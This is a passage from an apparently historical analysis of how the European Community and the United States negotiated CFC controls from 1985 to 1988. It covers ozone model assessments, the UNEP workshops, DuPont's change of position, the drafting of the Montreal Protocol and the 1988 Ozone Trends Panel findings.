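The same calculation for CFC-11 gives a cut of 79 per cent. Neither the Community's production capacity cap nor the Toronto Group's aerosol ban came close to cuts of this size.

The table gives the assessment's main predictions for the global ozone column.

| Releases of CFC-11 and CFC-12 | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide | Predicted loss of ozone |
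|---|---|---|
| Constant at the 1980 rate | Unchanged | 5–8% eventually in one-dimensional models, about 9% in two-dimensional models |
| Growing by up to 1.5% a year | Rising as before | Less than 3% after 70 years |
| Growing by 3% a year | Rising as before | 10% after 70 years, and still increasing rapidly |

The loss in the second case is smaller than in the first, although CFC releases are higher, because the other gases offset part of the damage. The outcome therefore depended heavily on how fast CFC use grew. In 1984 the companies that reported to the Chemical Manufacturers Association raised production of both gases by more than 7 per cent.

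Two-dimensional models, which represent latitude as well as height, had become good enough to use alongside the older single-column models. For constant releases, they predicted ozone losses of about 4 per cent in the tropics, 9 per cent in temperate regions and 14 per cent near the poles. Northern Europe would therefore lose more than the global average.

The new models also weakened an argument on each side. The Americans had argued that waiting might prove disastrous because ozone depletion was non-linear, but in two-dimensional models the loss grew almost in proportion to the chlorine. A sudden collapse therefore looked less likely, and so did the range in which the Community's defenders had supposed extra chlorine would do almost no harm.

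Cox and colleagues acknowledged that the models typically calculated 30 to 50 per cent less ozone above 35 kilometres than instruments measured, a discrepancy nobody could explain. When modellers varied the chemical data within their known uncertainties, the calculated ozone loss at constant CFC releases averaged 5.7 per cent, plus or minus 5.4, and large losses were more likely than one would infer from the average alone. The summary mentioned the Antarctic decline in two sentences and said that scientists were still analysing it.

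Joint sponsorship mattered because governments had previously been able to cite their own reports. The American National Academy of Sciences, Britain's environment department and the European Commission had all published separate assessments, while the CCOL's were short summaries that a small group wrote in a week. Because the Commission and NASA had both sponsored the new assessment, a European official could hardly dismiss the science as American. The assessment did not favour either policy, however, and a government that expected slow growth in CFC use could cite it as readily as one that expected fast growth.

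The Commission had postponed its policy review to wait for the assessment. In its November 1985 paper, it told ministers that the situation was the same as in previous years and that aerosol use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 was still 35 per cent below its 1976 level. But total Community output of the two gases had risen by more than 11 per cent in two years, from 288,979 tonnes in 1982 to 322,209 tonnes in 1984. The Commission expected to finish the review before the last stage of the protocol talks, so that Community law and the protocol would match.

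### Rome, May 1986: how fast would CFC use grow?

The first half of UNEP's workshop met in Rome from 26 to 30 May 1986, and its longest argument was about how fast demand for CFCs would grow. UNEP had sent out more than 170 requests for data on CFCs and received 18 responses. Michael Gibbs of ICF, an American consultancy, reviewed eleven papers on future demand and proposed that everyone test policies against annual growth rates of 1.2, 2.5 and 3.8 per cent from 1985 to 2050. At these rates, production in 2050 would be about 2, 5 and 11 times the 1985 level.

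British and industry experts said that nobody could forecast demand so far ahead. Steve Bickel of Britain's trade department suggested that modellers could use arbitrary figures, but Per Bakken of Norway objected. George Strongylis of the European Commission proposed a range of 0 to 5 per cent a year, and the workshop accepted it, according to UNEP.

This range was almost useless as a forecast, since production in 2050 could be anything from the 1985 level to 24 times as much. But it let scientists on both sides run the same cases. Every case assumed that CFC use would not fall without new controls.

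In Rome, researchers from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated that five chemicals could account for about 40 per cent of ozone-depleting emissions by 2075, weighted by the damage each chemical does. The five were CFC-113, two chlorine solvents and two halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. A limit on CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone, like the one in the Community's 1985 text, would not have covered any of them.

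The other finding concerned carbon dioxide and methane, which offset ozone loss. John Hoffman of EPA warned that governments might one day limit these gases to slow global warming. If they did, ozone would lose some of the protection that the reassuring forecasts depended on.

### Leesburg, September 1986: comparing the controls

Experts from 26 countries and the Commission met at Leesburg, Virginia, from 8 to 12 September to compare possible controls. Most of what follows comes from UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986).

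Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute, an American research group, tested the rival proposals in a single model. He assumed that production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 would otherwise grow by 1 per cent a year. The table shows the chlorine concentration that each policy would commit the stratosphere to by 2075.

| Policy | Chlorine, parts per billion |
|---|---|
| No new controls | 14 |
| Limits on particular uses, such as an aerosol ban | 12–14 |
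| Cap at existing production capacity | About 11 |
| Production held at the 1984 level | 7 |

Mintzer concluded that neither the Community's cap nor the Toronto Group's aerosol ban was adequate. His model probably understated the benefit of a ban, because he assumed that producers would sell the CFCs no longer needed for sprays to other users. Producers had unused capacity, so makers of foam and refrigerators were not held back by shortages and would have bought much more only if the ban had made CFCs cheaper.

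In a paper for the Commission, Guy Brasseur and Anne De Rudder, whose calculations the industry lobby CEFIC had presented in 1985, reached a result more favourable to the cap. They assumed that CFC use would grow by 3 per cent a year until it reached 1.5 times the 1984 level, and that the other gases would keep rising. On these assumptions, ozone loss peaked at 4 per cent in about 2070. Adding an aerosol ban reduced the loss in 2100 from 4 to 3 per cent. As in 1985, they used a single-column model, which took no account of latitude.

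Stephen Seidel of EPA calculated a much larger ozone loss under the cap, 7 per cent globally by 2050 and 14 per cent by 2075, but he had changed the policy. He argued that a fair world cap would give every country the Community's capacity per person, 1.77 kilograms. With nearly 5 billion people, that comes to almost 9 million tonnes a year, some twelve times what the reporting companies produced in 1984. The Community had proposed freezing capacity country by country, with a partial exemption for developing countries. Seidel had a good point about fairness, but his figures do not measure the effect of the Community's proposal.

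James Hammitt of RAND examined the question that had divided the two sides since 1983, whether to regulate now or wait five to ten years for better science. He compared two policies that would lead to the same total emissions, so that only their costs differed. Waiting would save the whole expense if controls proved unnecessary, but would require deeper cuts later if they were needed. Under a broad range of assumptions, acting at once was cheaper if the chance of eventually needing controls was above roughly 30 to 50 per cent, so a government could justify early action on cost without being certain of the harm. The result was sensitive to demand growth and the weight given to future costs.

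Two papers from Toronto Group countries proposed national limits on CFCs instead of focusing on spray cans. Canadian officials proposed a global emission limit, divided among countries according to population and national income, with a compulsory review every three to five years. Each government would decide how to stay within its share. Ingrid Kökeritz of Sweden's environment agency proposed limiting each country's "net use", defined as production plus imports minus exports, counting CFCs inside traded products and subtracting any that the country destroyed. Some experts thought that she wanted to regulate particular uses, so participants suggested calling the total "consumption" instead. Under her proposal, exported CFCs would count against the country that used them rather than the exporter.

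Robert Watson of NASA closed the scientific discussion by saying that ozone responds only to the total amount of chlorine in the stratosphere, regardless of whether it came from a spray can or a refrigerator, or from CFC-12 or CFC-113. This counted against both of the 1985 texts, because the Toronto Group's aerosol options covered only one use and the Community's text covered only two gases.

Watson also asked participants not to let the Antarctic hole influence their approach to a protocol. He said scientists needed one or two years to study it, after which governments should re-examine their policies. The case for controls therefore had to rest on the global forecasts. This protected the negotiations in case the hole turned out to have a natural cause, but it left out the only large ozone loss anyone had measured.

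Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, chaired the meeting and listed seven areas of agreement that he thought had emerged since Vienna. They included the views that CFCs had already harmed the ozone layer and would continue to do so, that the loss was worse further from the equator, and that virtually all countries now thought the risk serious enough to justify control measures. He called the list his personal view, and he represented one side of the dispute.

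The papers from Moscow and Tokyo partly support him. Boris Gidaspov of the Soviet Union said his country was working to replace CFCs in sprays, and Ichiro Araki of Japan's trade ministry proposed a provisional cap on production capacity until scientists could set a safe level of emissions. Japan had rejected any legal obligations in 1983.

The Toronto Group's experts had moved further than the Community's, and now largely accepted the European argument that a protocol should limit the total amount of CFCs and let each country decide where to cut back. Several experts still questioned whether the Community's cap would reduce emissions, and one pointed out that American firms had voluntarily cut their CFC-11 and CFC-12 capacity by about 30 per cent while European firms had not. Defenders of the cap answered that the Community could change the level if monitoring of the ozone layer justified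 it. Others supported an interim agreement with early reviews, but the workshop did not agree on how strict the first limit should be.

### DuPont and the industry alliance change position

In the same month the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an American lobby of CFC producers and users, announced that it would accept international limits. DuPont, the world's largest producer, then said the same. DuPont had helped found the Alliance in 1980 to fight an EPA plan for wider controls. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, call DuPont's decision the critical moment in the ozone controversy.

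DuPont's scientists prompted the change. In June 1986 Joe Steed and Mac McFarland began to review the evidence, using models and assumptions similar to those in the WMO assessment. By then, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the American cuts in sprays. Steed and McFarland found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every case they tested, and they recommended holding production at its current level. Senior managers agreed. In 1975 DuPont had pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but it now supported only a limit on growth.

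American producers had motives besides the science. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued EPA over its failure to regulate, and the agency had committed to deciding by late 1987 whether to issue new rules. An international limit would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors. American producers had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because the ban on sprays came without such a limit.

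Maxwell and Briscoe give most weight to profit. The American ban had left producers with excess capacity, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs had not risen for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for an estimated five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. But customers would not pay those prices while CFCs remained available, and only governments could restrict the supply. The higher price would matter little to makers of refrigerators and air conditioners, because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a new unit.

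This explains why DuPont could accept a limit, but it does not show that the company had planned to use regulation to replace its product. DuPont had stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, and its manager had said in Rome that it could not yet manufacture them successfully. It also wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while EPA wanted 10. The scientific review and the threat of American rules explain the timing better, since CFCs had been a poor business for years.

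European producers suspected a technical breakthrough, with some reason. According to Falkner, DuPont had spent about $70 million on its substitutes programme in the 1970s and revived it in 1986. Steed tried to persuade other producers through the Chemical Manufacturers Association. The European industry reluctantly accepted the case for limiting world production, but only at a level that allowed some growth. France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. The producers no longer had a common position, so European governments could no longer say that the whole industry rejected limits.

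### The American position of November 1986

In November 1986, shortly before talks on a protocol were due to open in Geneva, the State Department approved a negotiating position for the United States. It had three parts:

- an early freeze on combined emissions of the most damaging substances;
- scheduled cuts over the longer term, possibly as deep as 95 per cent, until only uses without commercial substitutes remained;
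- regular reviews of the science, after which governments could change the targets, the timetable or the list of chemicals.

The plan went much further than American industry had proposed. DuPont had accepted a limit on growth, while the government now wanted to eliminate most CFC emissions. The plan's maximum cut was also deeper than the 85 per cent that Hoffman had told the Leesburg workshop would stabilise CFC concentrations. Because the science was uncertain, the plan included reviews that would let governments relax the cuts if the findings changed.

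The United States no longer centred its proposal on an aerosol ban, so European governments could choose which uses to cut first. But a freeze would still have been much stricter than the Community's cap of 480,000 tonnes a year. The cap allowed Community output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 to grow by about 158,000 tonnes a year from its 1984 level of 322,209 tonnes, while a freeze at that level would have allowed no growth.

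Unlike the earlier American proposals, the new position would also have imposed costs on the United States, because it required cuts in CFC use in refrigeration, car air conditioning, foam and solvents.

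## December 1986 to September 1987: how the two sides reached the Montreal Protocol

When talks on a protocol opened in Geneva on 1 December 1986, the 25 governments present disagreed about what it should limit. The United States wanted to limit how much each country used, the Community how much each producer made, and Canada how much each country released into the air.

### Geneva, December 1986

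The American delegation presented the plan that Washington had approved in November, a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. According to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986), the limits would have applied to each country's "adjusted production", which was calculated in almost the same way as the "consumption" discussed at Leesburg (production plus imports, minus exports).

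The Community proposed an interim stage in which existing producers would limit their output of CFC-11 and CFC-12, possibly to the 1986 level. Governments would review the science and the economics before deciding on any further controls. This offer was already a concession, because the old capacity cap let producers use their idle plant and a freeze on output would not have.

Canada brought the quota scheme that its officials had outlined at Leesburg, which now weighted each country's share of world emissions 75 per cent by gross national product and 25 per cent by population. A country with 25 per cent of world output and 5 per cent of world population would get 20 per cent of the quota (0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 5), while one with the same population but 1 per cent of world output would get 2 per cent (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5). An expert from a developing country objected that the population element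 did not make up for a low national product. The Canadian delegate answered that the formula would at first be hardest on the major producers. This was probably true, since poor countries used so little that even a small quota might exceed their needs.

Several experts thought emission limits were impractical because the CFCs in refrigerators and foam escape only after a delay. The Canadian expert replied that such a delay hardly matters for gases that last for decades. Another delegate said that governments would need many new laws to track CFCs inside traded goods, and that if the matter was urgent they should regulate production. The main objection to the Community's plan was that a freeze on production would give existing producers a monopoly.

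The experts also split over which chemicals to cover. Half said that UNEP's Governing Council had authorised them to discuss only fully halogenated CFCs, and the other half wanted to add other substances, including halons. Everyone accepted CFC-11 and CFC-12, and most accepted CFC-113 and CFC-114.

Winfried Lang, the Austrian chairman, then wrote an informal note in his own name that put the rival wordings side by side in brackets. The first step in the note was a freeze, and any later reduction would depend on a two-thirds vote. The Community's representative asked to postpone the next session from February to April, because ministers would not settle a position until late March. Several delegations replied that everyone had known the date since September 1985, and UNEP kept the February date.

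### Vienna, February 1987

The Community therefore came to Vienna on 23 February without a decision from its ministers, but it had changed its position again. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on that session records that, under the new position, producing countries would freeze production at current levels, non-producing countries would freeze imports, and all of them would ban imports from countries outside the protocol. The Community agreed to study adjusted production and accepted that "some reduction in production" might be a sensible precaution, provided industry had time to adjust. On 19 March, ministers endorsed a freeze followed by a reduction.

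The American delegate said impatiently that another quarter of a million tonnes of CFCs had entered the atmosphere in the weeks since the Geneva session. He said many Americans thought some governments cared more about short-term profit than about future generations, citing the industry representatives on those governments' delegations. The United States had itself taken a DuPont expert to the Rome workshop. The delegate also compared protecting the ozone layer to strengthening a bridge, which engineers do without first proving that the bridge will collapse.

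Lang asked the delegates eight questions, and their answers left the Community isolated on the basis for controls. Most who addressed this wanted a treaty based on emissions or adjusted production. The Commission said adjusted production was too complicated to apply, and it was the only speaker to discuss whether its own preferred method would work in practice. One expert worried that producing nations would keep their limited output for their own users, leaving small countries with higher prices or no supply.

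Lang's second draft was the first to include figures. Countries would freeze CFCs at the 1986 level within one to three years and later cut them by between 10 and 50 per cent, with the exact figure and date left open. Under one option the cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voted against it, and under the other only if two-thirds voted for it.

More than 100 environmental groups asked for an 85 per cent cut within five years. Governments that favoured deep cuts were more cautious about restricting their own users. Nordic environment ministers, meeting in Helsinki during the session, asked their officials only to find out whether a 25 per cent cut in consumption was feasible before 1991.

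### Würzburg: the same controls in five models

The Americans had brought to Vienna an EPA analysis of how much ozone different controls would save. It came from a single simplified model, and nobody else had run the same cases, so other delegations could not judge it. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's head, said later that Europeans and Americans left Vienna with quite different predictions of ozone loss. He feared governments would use the disagreement as an excuse to do nothing.

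UNEP called seven modellers to Würzburg in West Germany on 9 and 10 April 1987. Four came from the United States and one each from Belgium, Britain and Norway. The Belgian was Guy Brasseur, whose calculations the European industry and the Commission had both used to defend the capacity cap. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments* (1987) describes nine cases that EPA prepared from Lang's draft. Each specified the chemicals covered, the size of the cut, the share of countries that complied and the growth of use in developing countries. All nine were run on a simplified model, and the modellers compared its results with those of four fuller models for some of the cases.

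The models' results agreed within a factor of two. For a freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12 with 80 per cent compliance in the developed world, their estimates of ozone loss in 2050 ranged from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent. A freeze on the main CFCs and halons in which every country took part would keep the loss below 2 per cent.

The choice of case made more difference than the choice of model. The table shows CFC-11 emissions for 2050 under EPA's assumptions, compared with about 342,000 tonnes in 1990.

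| Control in developed countries | Share of developed world obeying | CFC-11 emissions in 2050 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 80% | 990,000 |
| Freeze | 100% | 834,000 |
| 50% cut | 80% | 844,000 |
| 50% cut | 100% | 657,000 |

Projected emissions nearly doubled even in the last case, because EPA assumed that developing countries would increase their use to 2.5 times the world average per person. A freeze that all developed countries obeyed limited emissions about as much as a 50 per cent cut that a fifth of them ignored. This supported the Community's argument that a strict treaty would achieve little if large producers refused to sign it.

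The meeting weakened the Community's case in two other ways. Brasseur's model and the American ones produced similar results when they started from the same emissions, so the Community could no longer say that the science depended on which model was used. The modellers also found that limits on CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone would still let chlorine grow significantly, mainly because of CFC-113.

The models could all have been wrong despite their agreement. The modellers pointed out that all the models treated chemistry and radiation in similar ways, that a new discovery could shift every forecast at once, and that nobody had yet adequately tested any model against the real atmosphere. The models also shared EPA's assumptions about future demand. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments* (1987), an addendum of 24 April, reports extra runs in which future ozone loss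 depended strongly on whether developing countries already accounted for 25 per cent of emissions or only 10 per cent. At the next session the argument moved from the models to the forecasts of demand. Representatives of the European CFC industry questioned the growth rates and the developing countries' share of emissions, while an EPA official thought that growth in developing countries was probably underestimated.

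On 26 March the British environment minister, William Waldegrave, told Parliament that a model being developed in Cambridge would let his department make "its own independent assessments" of the science (Hansard, 1987). Community ministers had first accepted a cut three weeks before the Würzburg meeting, so the meeting was not the reason for that decision.

### Geneva, April 1987

Tolba attended the third session, from 27 to 30 April, and told the delegates that they could no longer cite scientific disagreement as a reason to oppose regulation. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the session, he proposed freezing production at 1986 levels in 1990, then cutting it by 20 per cent of that level every two years until it reached zero in 2000. Scientists would review the evidence in 1992 and 1996 to confirm whether the cuts were still needed. His plan went further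 than the American one, which allowed uses that had no substitute.

The Community offered three stages:

- a freeze on CFCs at 1986 levels within two years of the treaty's entry into force, with a ban on CFC imports from countries outside it;
- an automatic cut of 20 per cent in production and imports after the freeze;
- a review every four years to decide on further cuts.

The Commission's representative called 20 per cent the strictest control that the largest possible number of countries would accept. Japan agreed that many countries could not support strict measures, and the Soviet Union wanted to start at modest levels if necessary. Switzerland asked for a 50 per cent cut within five years, and Norway thought even Lang's text might be too weak.

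West Germany spoke separately from the Community. Its delegate acknowledged that scientists had not strictly proved that CFCs harm human health. But he said that CFCs act so slowly that proof would probably come only when it was too late to respond, so governments should severely restrict all emissions now. He added that German law would allow a partial or total ban on CFC use. Italy, in contrast, said that the Community's proposal fully reflected its own position.

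Tolba negotiated privately with a small group of heads of delegation and then reported the outcome. They agreed to freeze CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113 and to cut production by 20 per cent two to four years later. They also agreed to count the chemicals together, each weighted by its ozone depletion potential, which is how much a tonne of it damages the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11. The provisional values were 0.8 for CFC-113 and 10 for halon 1301. A country could therefore keep 100 tonnes of CFC-113 for cleaning electronics if it gave up an extra 80 tonnes of CFC-12. The Commission's representative warned that the Community's proposals still covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12.

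The two sides did not agree on a further cut of 30 per cent. Tolba's text offered two versions. The first would bring in the cut within six years if a majority voted for it, and the second within eight years unless two-thirds voted against it. If the parties could not agree, the total cut would stay at 20 per cent under the first version and rise to 50 per cent under the second.

### Production or consumption

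A working group under Essam Hawas of Egypt dealt with the formula. The Commission repeated its 1985 argument that a limit on supply is easy to enforce and lets the market find the cheapest cuts. It added that such a limit gives every user a reason to switch to substitutes. Sweden replied that every country should take responsibility for reducing its own use.

The choice also determined who would bear the burden of the cuts. Suppose that an exporting bloc makes 100 units of CFCs, uses 70 at home and sells 30 abroad. A second country makes 100 units and uses them all. A group of importers makes none and buys the exporter's 30. All agree to a 50 per cent cut. The table shows the limits each would face.

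| | Before | Limit on production only | Limit on consumption only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter makes | 100 | 50 | No limit | 50 |
| Exporter uses | 70 | Up to 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Second country makes | 100 | 50 | No limit | 50 |
| Second country uses | 100 | Up to 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Importers use | 30 | Possibly none | Up to 15 | Up to 15 |

If only production were limited, the exporter could keep all 50 units for its own users. Their supply would fall by 29 per cent, and the importers would lose their entire supply. The importers could not build plants of their own, because they had produced nothing before and their limit would be zero. The second country had no exports to divert, so its users would face the full 50 per cent cut, and its firms could take over the exporter's customers only by leaving their own short. The Community, which exported about a third of its sales,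 was in the exporter's position.

A limit on consumption alone would reverse these advantages. The exporter's users would have to cut from 70 to 35, and importers could buy their 15 units from anyone. Firms in the second country could win all of that trade if they had idle capacity, as American producers did, and the exporter's output would then fall to 35. A consumption limit would also leave an environmental gap, because producers could make any amount for sale to countries outside the treaty.

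With limits on both production and use, the exporter could make 50 units but use only 35. It would have to sell the other 15 abroad or not make them, so it could not protect its own users at the importers' expense. Its rivals could not expand output to capture the trade unless they used less than their limit at home. World production would fall from 200 to 100, the total the three groups could use.

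In April the Community was ready to accept limits on production and imports, but its representative spoke of "extreme difficulty" in moving further towards consumption control. The working group nevertheless combined proposals from Sweden and the Commission into one formula, under which each country would first freeze its production and imports separately, and later cut both production and consumption. The text left the percentages open and went to national governments for a decision.

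Negotiators also had to decide whether to count CFCs inside traded products such as refrigerators, as Sweden had wanted at Leesburg. Under the final treaty, countries count only bulk chemicals, so a country that imports a refrigerator does not have to count the gas inside it. This makes the calculations much easier but lets some consumption move abroad unrecorded.

### The summer drafts

Tolba continued the talks with smaller groups in Brussels on 29 and 30 June and in Geneva in early July. Lawyers then met in The Hague to put the results into treaty language. The outcome was UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), dated 15 July. According to a footnote in the draft, Tolba inserted all the figures in the article on controls after the Brussels meeting. The table lists the main numbers from Lang's February draft through to the treaty.

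| | Lang, February | Tolba, April | Draft of 15 July | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on CFCs at 1986 level | Within 1–3 years | Within 2 years | Within 1 year | From July 1989 |
| First cut | 10–50%, subject to a vote | 20% within 4 years | 20% within 4 years | 20% from July 1993 |
| Second cut | Optional, size open | A further 30% within 6 or 8 years, subject to a vote | To 50% of 1986 level within 8 or 10 years, unless parties vote against | To 50% of 1986 level from July 1998, unless parties vote against |
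| Halons | Undecided | Undecided | Possible freeze within 3 years | Freeze from 1992 |

The decisive change came between April and July. The April text left open whether the second cut would need a vote in favour. Under the July text, the cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of world consumption, voted to stop it.

Other questions were still open in July. The draft had the halon freeze in brackets and noted a need for more data on halons. The lawyers had received a proposal to treat the territory of a regional economic integration organisation as a single unit, but they had too little time and too few delegations to discuss it fully.

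### Montreal and the final compromises

Delegates met in Montreal for preliminary talks from 8 September and for the conference from 14 to 16 September. Fifty-five states took part, including every Community member except Ireland. The terms below come mainly from UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), which contains the original treaty.

Under the Protocol, each country had to halve its consumption of the five listed CFCs from the 1986 level by the year beginning in July 1998, and producing countries had to halve production too. The deadline was nine and a half years after the treaty took effect, close to the slower of the two options in the July draft. Cancelling this second cut would require support from two-thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption. The Americans gave up their schedule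 of cuts towards 95 per cent and got a preamble that names elimination as the "ultimate objective", subject to developments in science. The 50 per cent cut fell well short of the roughly 85 per cent that scientists thought necessary to stop CFCs building up in the atmosphere.

The cut was much deeper than any the Community had proposed. If its 1986 output was about the same as in 1984, its producers could make roughly 161,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 a year from 1998, a third of what the old capacity cap allowed. They could produce up to 48,000 tonnes more to supply developing countries or to replace output from plants that closed elsewhere.

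Community users had an easier way to comply than American ones. The Community used about 219,000 tonnes of the two gases in 1984, so it needed to cut about 109,000. Its spray cans had taken about 114,000 tonnes in 1983. If it stopped using CFCs in sprays and its other uses did not grow, it could meet the whole consumption limit for the two gases. American firms had already converted their sprays and had to cut other uses. By accepting 1986 as the base year, the United States gave up the credit for past action that it had demanded in 1985. The Community would have to do roughly what the Nordic countries had asked of it in 1983, unless it chose to cut CFC use in foam or solvents instead.

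The treaty allowed extra production of 10 per cent, rising to 15 per cent in 1998, which softened the limits for exporters and reassured importing countries in the developing world. Poorer countries could delay the controls for ten years as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. The July draft had proposed a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms. Another clause let a country count plants already under construction towards its 1986 production. This suited the Soviet Union, which had objected to 1986 as a base year.

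The Commission had insisted since April that other countries treat the Community as a single unit. Goods moved more freely between its members than across other borders, and a separate consumption limit for each member would have required officials to track CFCs sold from France to Belgium, for example. A single limit would also let some members increase their consumption if others cut theirs by more. The Americans had worried since 1984 that the Community might sign on behalf of members that did not comply.

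Under the compromise, member states could meet their consumption limits jointly, but only if all of them and the Community itself joined the Protocol. Each producing state kept its own production limit. The New Zealand minister said his delegation had brokered this arrangement between the Americans and the Community (Riddell, 1987, *N.Z. signs pact to protect ozone layer*). Denmark, speaking for the Community, declared at the end of the conference that every member state would sign, although Ireland was not there.

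A high threshold for entry into force protects the countries that ratify a treaty early, because the treaty doesn't bind them while large competitors remain free. American producers had reason to want one after 1978. The July draft required at least nine ratifications, and possibly also that the ratifying countries had together made 60 per cent of the world's controlled substances in 1986. The final text raised the minimum to eleven ratifications and changed the test to two-thirds of world consumption, according to the UN copy reproduced by Qanoon, an Omani legal database.

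The change from production to consumption mattered to the Community. Scientists at the April session estimated world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 at about 780,000 tonnes in 1985. The Community's 1984 output was 41 per cent of that, so on these rough figures it could have blocked a treaty that needed 60 per cent of production. It used only about 28 per cent, so the other consumers could have met the new test without it, but only if almost all of them ratified. In practice, neither side could have brought the treaty into force without the other.

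The Protocol required each party to ban imports of bulk CFCs and halons from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The parties would later list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those from non-parties too, then study whether to restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. A non-party that obeyed the controls could apply for an exemption. These rules were meant to stop producers from moving plants to countries without limits.

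A legal expert from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the body of rules on world trade, told the April session that such bans could be lawful. The GATT let governments restrict trade to protect human, animal or plant life or health. But he warned that the more goods the bans covered, the more likely a challenge would be.

The Community itself had offered the ban on imports from non-parties, which would have cost it little because it was a large exporter. Limits on exports to non-parties would have cost it more, and the July draft still had them in brackets. The treaty allowed industrial countries to keep exporting to non-parties, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract these exports from their consumption. In the earlier example, an exporter that used 35 units at home and sold 15 to a non-party would have a recorded consumption of 50, which is 15 over its limit. To keep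 the customer, it would have to supply its own users with 15 fewer units.

### What moved the Community

The Community changed its position in steps. It offered a production freeze in December 1986, accepted the idea of a reduction in February and March 1987, offered a 20 per cent cut in April, and agreed to a 50 per cent cut in September. The timing of each pressure on the Community can therefore be compared with these steps.

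The changes of presidency match only part of this sequence. The Community made its cautious December offer under Britain and accepted a cut under Belgium. The automatic 50 per cent cut also came under Belgium, in the Brussels talks of 29 and 30 June, just before Denmark took over. The Danes may have helped ministers to accept that figure, but they did not put it into the text.

West Germany's change mattered more because it altered the choice facing the other members. Under the unanimity rule, Bonn could not force a stricter policy on Britain or France, but it could restrict CFCs at home, as its delegate reminded the April session. French and British producers would then have lost sales in one of the Community's largest markets, and Community ministers would have faced the differing national rules that their environmental laws were meant to prevent. This made a common cut that the other members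 could shape easier to accept than it had been when all the large members opposed one. The records do not show that Bonn made this threat directly.

Tolba's influence is the easiest to trace. In April he called for CFCs to be phased out by 2000, which made a 50 per cent cut look moderate. He moved the bargaining from plenary sessions, where governments read out fixed positions, to small meetings of delegation heads. Under his drafts, a cut that might have needed a vote in favour would take effect unless the parties voted to stop it. But he had no power to impose his figures, and governments could have restored the brackets around disputed text at Montreal.

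The effect of the American threat of trade restrictions is harder to assess. In February 1987 Senators Max Baucus and John Chafee introduced bills to cut American CFC use and restrict imports from countries without similar controls. Staff from both houses of Congress attended the April session, where the American delegate said that a treaty should make it "unprofitable" for countries to refuse their share of responsibility. American law could have been worse for European firms than a treaty, because Congress could have written rules for imported cars, refrigerators and electronics without consulting them. A treaty with trade bans posed a similar risk to the Community if it stayed outside, because it exported so much of its output.

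Two things weakened the threat. The Protocol's trade bans would take effect only if the treaty did, and the Community had enough weight to make the treaty's entry into force very difficult. The US government was also divided. Benedick recalls that the negotiators faced unexpected late opposition from within the Reagan administration. The threat probably did less to settle the figure of 50 per cent than to convince the Community that some agreement was better than none.

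New evidence from Antarctica came too late to affect the outcome. While the delegates were in Montreal, scientists were flying instruments into the ozone hole on a converted U-2 spy plane and a DC-8. They announced their first results, which showed high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet, about two weeks after the signing.

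## 1988 to 1990 and after: the Community's turn to a phase-out and the explanations offered for it

The Montreal Protocol committed industrial countries to halving their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Eighteen months after signing it, the Community decided to end CFC use, and in 1990 it asked for an earlier deadline than the United States wanted. Scholars disagree about why the Community gave way in 1987. A good explanation should also account for how quickly it then went further.

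### The Antarctic flights and the trends report

The aircraft that flew into the ozone hole during the Montreal conference found chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone. Maxwell and Briscoe consider this definitive proof that chlorine caused the hole. But the flights covered one region in one season, so they did not show whether CFCs had thinned the ozone layer anywhere else.

The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists working with NASA, took up that question in a report of 15 March 1988. According to Hansard (1988), the Labour MP Allan Roberts read out its main findings to the House of Commons that July:

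- Over Antarctica in spring, the ozone column had shrunk by more than 50 per cent, and at heights of 15 to 20 kilometres up to 95 per cent of the ozone had gone.
- Between 30 and 64 degrees north, a band that includes Britain, most of Europe, the United States and Japan, ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986.
- In the winter months the loss in that band was 2.3 to 6.2 per cent.

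The panel concluded that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the ozone loss over Antarctica, but said only that CFCs and other trace gases might explain the loss in the north "wholly or in part".

Until then, opponents of controls could say that nobody had observed a loss of total ozone outside Antarctica. Scientists had now measured one over the most populated part of the northern hemisphere, and it was close to the lower end of the 3 to 5 per cent that the Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer (CCOL) had predicted in 1983 for many decades ahead. UNEP's 1981 figures implied that a lasting loss of 1.7 to 3 per cent would eventually add roughly 5 to 18 per cent to cases of non-melanoma skin cancer. The true increase would probably be smaller, because the loss was greatest in winter, when the sun is weak.

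The US Senate had approved the Protocol unanimously on 14 March, one day before the report came out. The date comes from President Reagan's statement on ratification, which Sunstein quotes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*.

### DuPont and ICI

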